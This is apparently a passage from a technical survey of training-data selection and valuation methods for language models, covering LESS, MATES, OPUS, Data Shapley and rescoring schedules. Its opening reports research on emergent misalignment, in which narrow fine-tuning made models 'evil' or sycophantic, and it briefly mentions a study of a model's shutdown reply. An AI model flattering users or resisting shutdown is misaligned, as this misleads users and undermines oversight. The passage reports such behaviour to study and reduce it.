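Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in mathematics. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for how "evil" or flattering they were.

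They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured the trait again. The trait fell substantially in every setting, whether ordinary influence functions or Concept Influence had scored the examples, and it fell further with Concept Influence. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of the examples could make the model considerably worse than training on all of them. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high.

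Two other methods take less compute because they use the concept direction without computing gradients. The vector filter scores an example by the concept's strength in its text. The projection difference takes the strength in the training answer and subtracts the strength in the answer the model would already give. If both answers have a strength of 3, the vector filter gives 3 but the projection difference gives 0, because the model has nothing new to learn about the concept from that example.

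For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142, and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but were less reliable when it didn't, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

On real data, however, the simplest method, the vector filter, did best. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did about as well as ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections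 and better on larger ones. Using a concept direction therefore seems worthwhile, but the influence calculation does not always improve results enough to justify the extra computation.

### Do values carry over to a larger model?

Developers could save a lot of computation by valuing data with a small model and using the values to train a large one, but comparisons across model sizes suggest that this is risky for individual texts. In Anthropic's study, the top texts for the shutdown reply in the smallest model had little in common with those in the largest. Many of the replies studied came from an assistant larger than any of the four models analyzed, and the researchers were unsure how far their findings applied to it.

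Two models trained on the same data can still make different errors, so the same example may help one more than the other. A small model that gives an answer a probability of 0.3 can learn a lot from a text that repeats the answer, but a large model that gives it 0.99 can learn almost nothing. A difficult proof may help only the large model, if the small one hasn't learned enough to benefit from it.

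These comparisons of top-ranked texts are only indirect evidence. A direct test would be to value the same texts for the same queries in both models and measure the correlation. This would require several runs of each model, because in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models, the scores of individual blocks hardly agreed between seeds even at the same size. A correlation of 0.05 between a small and a large model could therefore be due to the seeds alone. Values for whole types of data were more stable between seeds, so they may be more likely to transfer between model sizes.

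## Should training data be chosen again as the model changes?

Scores computed at one checkpoint can go out of date as the model learns, but recomputing them uses resources that could have gone into more training. Repeated scoring has improved language models in several experiments, most clearly in pretraining. The extra compute isn't always justified, because simple methods such as removing duplicates or redrawing random data often achieve much of the same gain. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that tests of partly refreshed scores have not compared refreshing with using the same compute for more training.

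### Scoring the data once

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, select data for instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests. The developer supplies a few examples of the skill they want, and LESS searches about 270,000 candidates for data that would teach it:

1. Fine-tune a model with LoRA on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
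2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for each candidate, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compare each update with the average gradient of the target examples, using cosine similarity, and add up the results over the checkpoints.
4. Keep the 5% of candidates with the highest scores, and train the final model on them.

The first stage uses random data because the scores depend on the checkpoints, and the checkpoints depend on the selected data. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, which would otherwise favor short answers.

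Xia and colleagues tested three base models on three benchmarks. The 5% of the training data that LESS selected beat a random 5% in all nine cases, and beat the full dataset in five. For Llama-2-7B on TydiQA, a test of question answering in nine languages, the scores were 56.2 for LESS, 54.0 for the full dataset and 52.7 for random selection. Data selected with Llama-2-7B also worked better than random data for training a larger Llama model and Mistral-7B, so a selection made with one model can be useful for another even if the values of individual texts don't carry over.

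LESS computes its scores only once, but its results depend heavily on the model state it uses. With gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, skipping the first stage, the average result was 46.2, barely better than the 46.0 for random selection. Training the model on 5% of the data before scoring raised the average to 49.3, and training it on all of the data raised it to 50.5. Part of the gap may come from the formula. The original model had no saved Adam averages, so Xia and colleagues had to use the version for plain gradient descent.

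LESS took 48 hours on one GPU to compute the gradients, and then less than a minute to select data for a new task. This is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. In a later test on a 410-million-parameter model, LESS used about 39 times as much compute as training on random data and raised average accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.6%.

### Relearning which data help

That test comes from Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, which trains a small second model to predict what the main model would learn from each text. The main model trains for 50,000 steps, in stages of 10,000:

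1. Train the main model on random data for the first stage.
2. Take a sample of held-out texts. For each one, train a copy of the current model on it for a single step and record how much the loss falls on a reference task.
3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small language model, to predict these results from the texts alone.
4. Use BERT to score the whole corpus, then draw 20% of it at random, favoring texts with high scores.
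5. Train the main model on the selected texts for the next stage, then return to step 2.

The second step measures step credit directly, without a first-order approximation. This measurement is too slow to apply to every text, so MATES needs BERT.

The table compares MATES with two static methods. SemDeDup removes texts that are nearly identical in meaning, and QuRating selects texts by quality ratings learned from a larger model. Accuracy is the average over nine tasks, and compute includes selection:

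| Method | Accuracy, 410 million parameters | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Compute for the larger model (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 46.4% | 1.00 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 47.1% | 1.08 |
| QuRating | 45.2% | 46.9% | 2.13 |
| MATES | 45.8% | 47.5% | 1.13 |

The larger model reached the accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of its total compute. Judging by the standard errors of the separate tasks, the limited number of test questions alone gives each average an uncertainty of just under half a point. So the lead over random selection is probably real, but the 0.4-point lead over SemDeDup on the larger model could be due to chance.

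Yu and colleagues also compared static and repeated scoring. For the static version, they trained BERT once, on results from either step 10,000 or step 50,000, and used it throughout. Its predictions never had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the measured results at any checkpoint, while the regularly updated version reached about 0.7 by step 40,000. The static versions also selected data that led to lower accuracy, especially early in training. This is good evidence for rescoring, since both versions used the same kind of score.

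Their examples of texts whose scores changed are less convincing. Among 80,000 sampled texts, a blog story ranked first at step 10,000 but 6,376th at step 20,000, and a Wikipedia passage about football fell from near the top at step 20,000 to 22,998th at step 30,000. Texts chosen because they ranked near the top at one checkpoint would tend to fall at the next even if only noise had changed. The blog story also stayed within the top 8%, so a method that keeps about a fifth of the data would probably still have chosen it.

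### Comparisons at equal compute

A method can find better data and still produce a worse model if scoring takes too much of the compute budget. If scoring takes 20 units of a budget of 100, training on the selected data for 80 units must improve the model more than training on random data for 100. Yin and Rush (2025), reviewed by Luo and colleagues, made this comparison for fine-tuning. When all methods had the same compute for training, compute-heavy scores based on gradients or the model's loss selected the best data. When the same total also had to cover scoring, methods that need little compute, based on word counts or text similarity, did best at small and medium budgets. Yin and Rush estimated that gradient-based selection is worth the compute only when the model being trained is about ten times larger than the one that computes the scores.

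Computing a gradient for every candidate example takes about as much compute as training the scoring model on all of them once, so a smaller scoring model reduces the compute needed. Reusing the gradients for several tasks also helps. In Yin and Rush's tests with a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, gradient-based selection became competitive when the gradient computation was shared across ten tasks.

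Each rescoring repeats this computation, so several methods rescore only part of the data. According to Luo and colleagues, Su and colleagues (2026) found that LESS-type scores still had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with fresh scores after 40 steps, but the top tenth by the old scores missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the top tenth by fresh scores. Rescoring the most promising 30% of examples recovered the right selection. In *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026), which trains small models on reasoning examples, rescoring everything before each epoch lengthened training by about 53%. The method almost never selected examples outside the top 20% by a fixed quality score, and rescoring only that 20% cut the extra time to 10.6%.

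Repeated selection also has an advantage that has nothing to do with the scores, because a model that gets a new subset every epoch sees more of the data. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026), image classifiers trained on 30% of the data per epoch did better with a new random subset each time than with the fixed subsets from several selection methods. *DataFlex* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.2-3B:

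| Selection | Average score, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|
| Static baseline | 0.319 |
| Two methods that score the data before training | 0.344 and 0.345 |
| Random selection during training | 0.431 |
| Selection by loss during training | 0.429 |
| Best method, which changes the weights of examples | 0.453 |

Random selection accounts for most of the difference between the static baseline and the best method, except on Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.393, compared with 0.394 for the static baseline and 0.452 for LESS. A comparison of static and repeated scoring therefore needs randomly redrawn data as a control. Without it, researchers may attribute to the scores a gain that any fresh data would have produced.

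*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for repeated selection in pretraining. At every step, OPUS scores each candidate in a pool by how far the optimizer's actual update on it would move the model toward a lower loss on a reference set. It beat random selection by an average of 2.2 percentage points on ten benchmarks and also did better than widely used static filters. Scoring added only 4.7% to the compute, so comparing methods at equal training tokens is nearly the same as comparing them at equal compute. Combining OPUS with a static filter worked better than OPUS alone.

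The reference set consisted of training texts that resembled benchmark questions, so some of the advantage over general quality filters may come from choosing data suited to the benchmarks rather than from rescoring the data as the model changes. A test that used the same reference set but took all scores from a single checkpoint would show how much rescoring contributes.

### Selecting only at the start and the end

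Wang, Song and colleagues found that the first and last batches of a run had the most influence on the final model, so they tried selecting data only at those times. They trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the Pile. At each selection step, they drew twice as many examples as they needed, compared their gradients with those of a small validation batch, and trained on the half whose gradients matched best. At all other steps, they used random examples.

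Selecting data during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement. According to Wang, Song and colleagues, the model went through the whole dataset under every schedule, so the schedules changed the timing of the examples but not which ones it saw.

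The result supports this account of when data matter most. However, selecting data in the middle steps added little when data were also selected at both ends of the run, and it might have added more on its own. The saving also depends on the length of the run. With this schedule, a run of 22,000 steps selects data in 18% of its steps, but a run of 100,000 steps would do so in 82%. A developer would have to find the right schedule for each run, and the best guide to it, the influence of each batch, is available only after training.

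### Using scores from an earlier run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues instead computed scores in one run to clean the data for the next. They trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile and recorded each text's In-Run Data Shapley value. About 16% of the texts had a negative total value. A new GPT-2 trained without these texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Removing texts according to influence functions also sped up training, but slightly less.

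We would not expect removing texts at random to have this effect, because it leaves the mix of data the same. The scores must therefore have carried information from the first run to the second, even though individual scores in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models barely agreed between runs. The two findings are compatible because small effects add up over a large group. Suppose the scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, and we remove 100,000 examples that averaged one standard deviation below the mean in the first run. In the second run, they would average 0.05 standard deviations below the mean, which is negligible for a single example. But their total would be 5,000 standard deviations below that of an average group of the same size, while independent random variation would typically move it by only about 316.

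Some texts may also be harmful in almost any run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found many noisy texts among those with negative values, and the lowest-valued texts in the Pythia experiment included long strings of hexadecimal digits and lists of pixel values. A single scoring can find such data but is less suited to texts that help at one stage and harm at another. Part of the improvement may also come from a closer match between the cleaned data and the validation set, since some of the removed texts came from different domains.

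If the first run is done only to produce scores and each later run is 25% shorter, it takes four later runs to recover the compute used by the first. The method makes most sense for a developer who needs the first model anyway or expects to train on the same data many times.

Engstrom and colleagues' metagradient descent repeatedly trains a model and adjusts the dataset using exact derivatives like MAGIC's. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, it beat earlier selection methods and training on all the data. In a competition to select images and captions for pretraining, it doubled the previous leader's improvement. But each round takes as much compute as several training runs, so the method is worthwhile only if it produces a large gain or a dataset that many models can use.

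### How far ahead a score should look

Step credit ignores what happens after the step that uses an example, while a score for the whole run depends on a long chain of approximations. In their paper on the accuracy of trajectory-based methods, Deng and colleagues treat these as two ends of one scale. At each step, their method draws a batch of candidate examples, estimates how much each would lower the validation loss K steps later, and trains on the best ones. The score is the step credit when K = 0 and the effect on the final model when K equals the number of remaining steps. Nobody can compute the effect on the final model before the run finishes, so developers estimate it from an earlier run.

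An invented example shows why an intermediate K can work best. Example P lowers the loss by 0.10 at once, but half of its effect disappears with every later step. Example Q lowers it by only 0.06, but 90% of its effect survives each step. Suppose the error in the estimates also grows by 0.001 per step:

| Steps ahead | True effect of P | True effect of Q | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0 |
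| 5 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

If 25 steps remain, Q is the better choice. The step credit is higher for P because it doesn't account for how quickly P's effect fades. A score based on the estimated effect after 25 steps measures the right quantity, but its error is much larger than the difference between the examples. A score based on the estimated effect after five steps reliably identifies Q.

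A lower learning rate makes a longer horizon worthwhile, because each step adds a smaller error. A lower rate also makes effects fade more slowly, so it takes more steps to see which ones last. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the longest they tried, the best horizon at the lowest rate may be longer still.

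They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on a small part of Tulu3, a set of instructions, and tested it on TydiQA. The online methods scored candidates during training, with a horizon of two steps for AdamW-influence, while the offline methods used scores from an earlier run. The table gives the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

| Method | Full fine-tuning, half kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
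|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence was best in every column, though when the model trained on 80% of the candidates, its lead over the offline version was smaller than the reported margins of error. The offline scores use a longer horizon than the online ones and come from the model states of a different run. Either difference could explain the gap, so the test with different horizons is better evidence that a shorter horizon can help. Deng and colleagues compared these methods only with one another. Without a result for random selection, the table can't show whether any of them is worth the computation.

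### Narrow targets and redundant data

All of these methods favor data that help with the validation examples, so their results depend on the choice of those examples as well as on the scoring. LESS used only nine for TydiQA, one per language, and the Llama experiment used 16. When Yu and colleagues replaced their usual reference task in MATES with science questions, accuracy on similar questions rose slightly, but the average across all nine tasks fell from 45.9% to 45.5% or 45.8%, depending on the question format. Using a broad set of instructions as the reference instead gave an average of 46.0%.

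Repeated selection can make this worse, because the same narrow target determines what the model sees at every stage. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes training a 120-billion-parameter model with OPUS, reports that the reference set was biased in a way that mattered for the model's intended use. Scoring alone would have removed much of the data the model most needed, so the developers set aside some data to train on regardless of its score.

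Selecting only the highest-scoring examples can also fill a batch with near-copies. LESS, for example, gives two identical examples the same score. MATES and OPUS reduce the problem by drawing examples at random, with higher-scoring examples more likely to be drawn. OPUS also lowers the score of a candidate that resembles those it has already picked for the same step.

Redundancy is also one of the better arguments for rescoring. A method that scores examples only once, before training, would give the identical examples A and B from the earlier run the same score. A method that rescores after the model has trained on A would give B a much lower score and could choose a different example.
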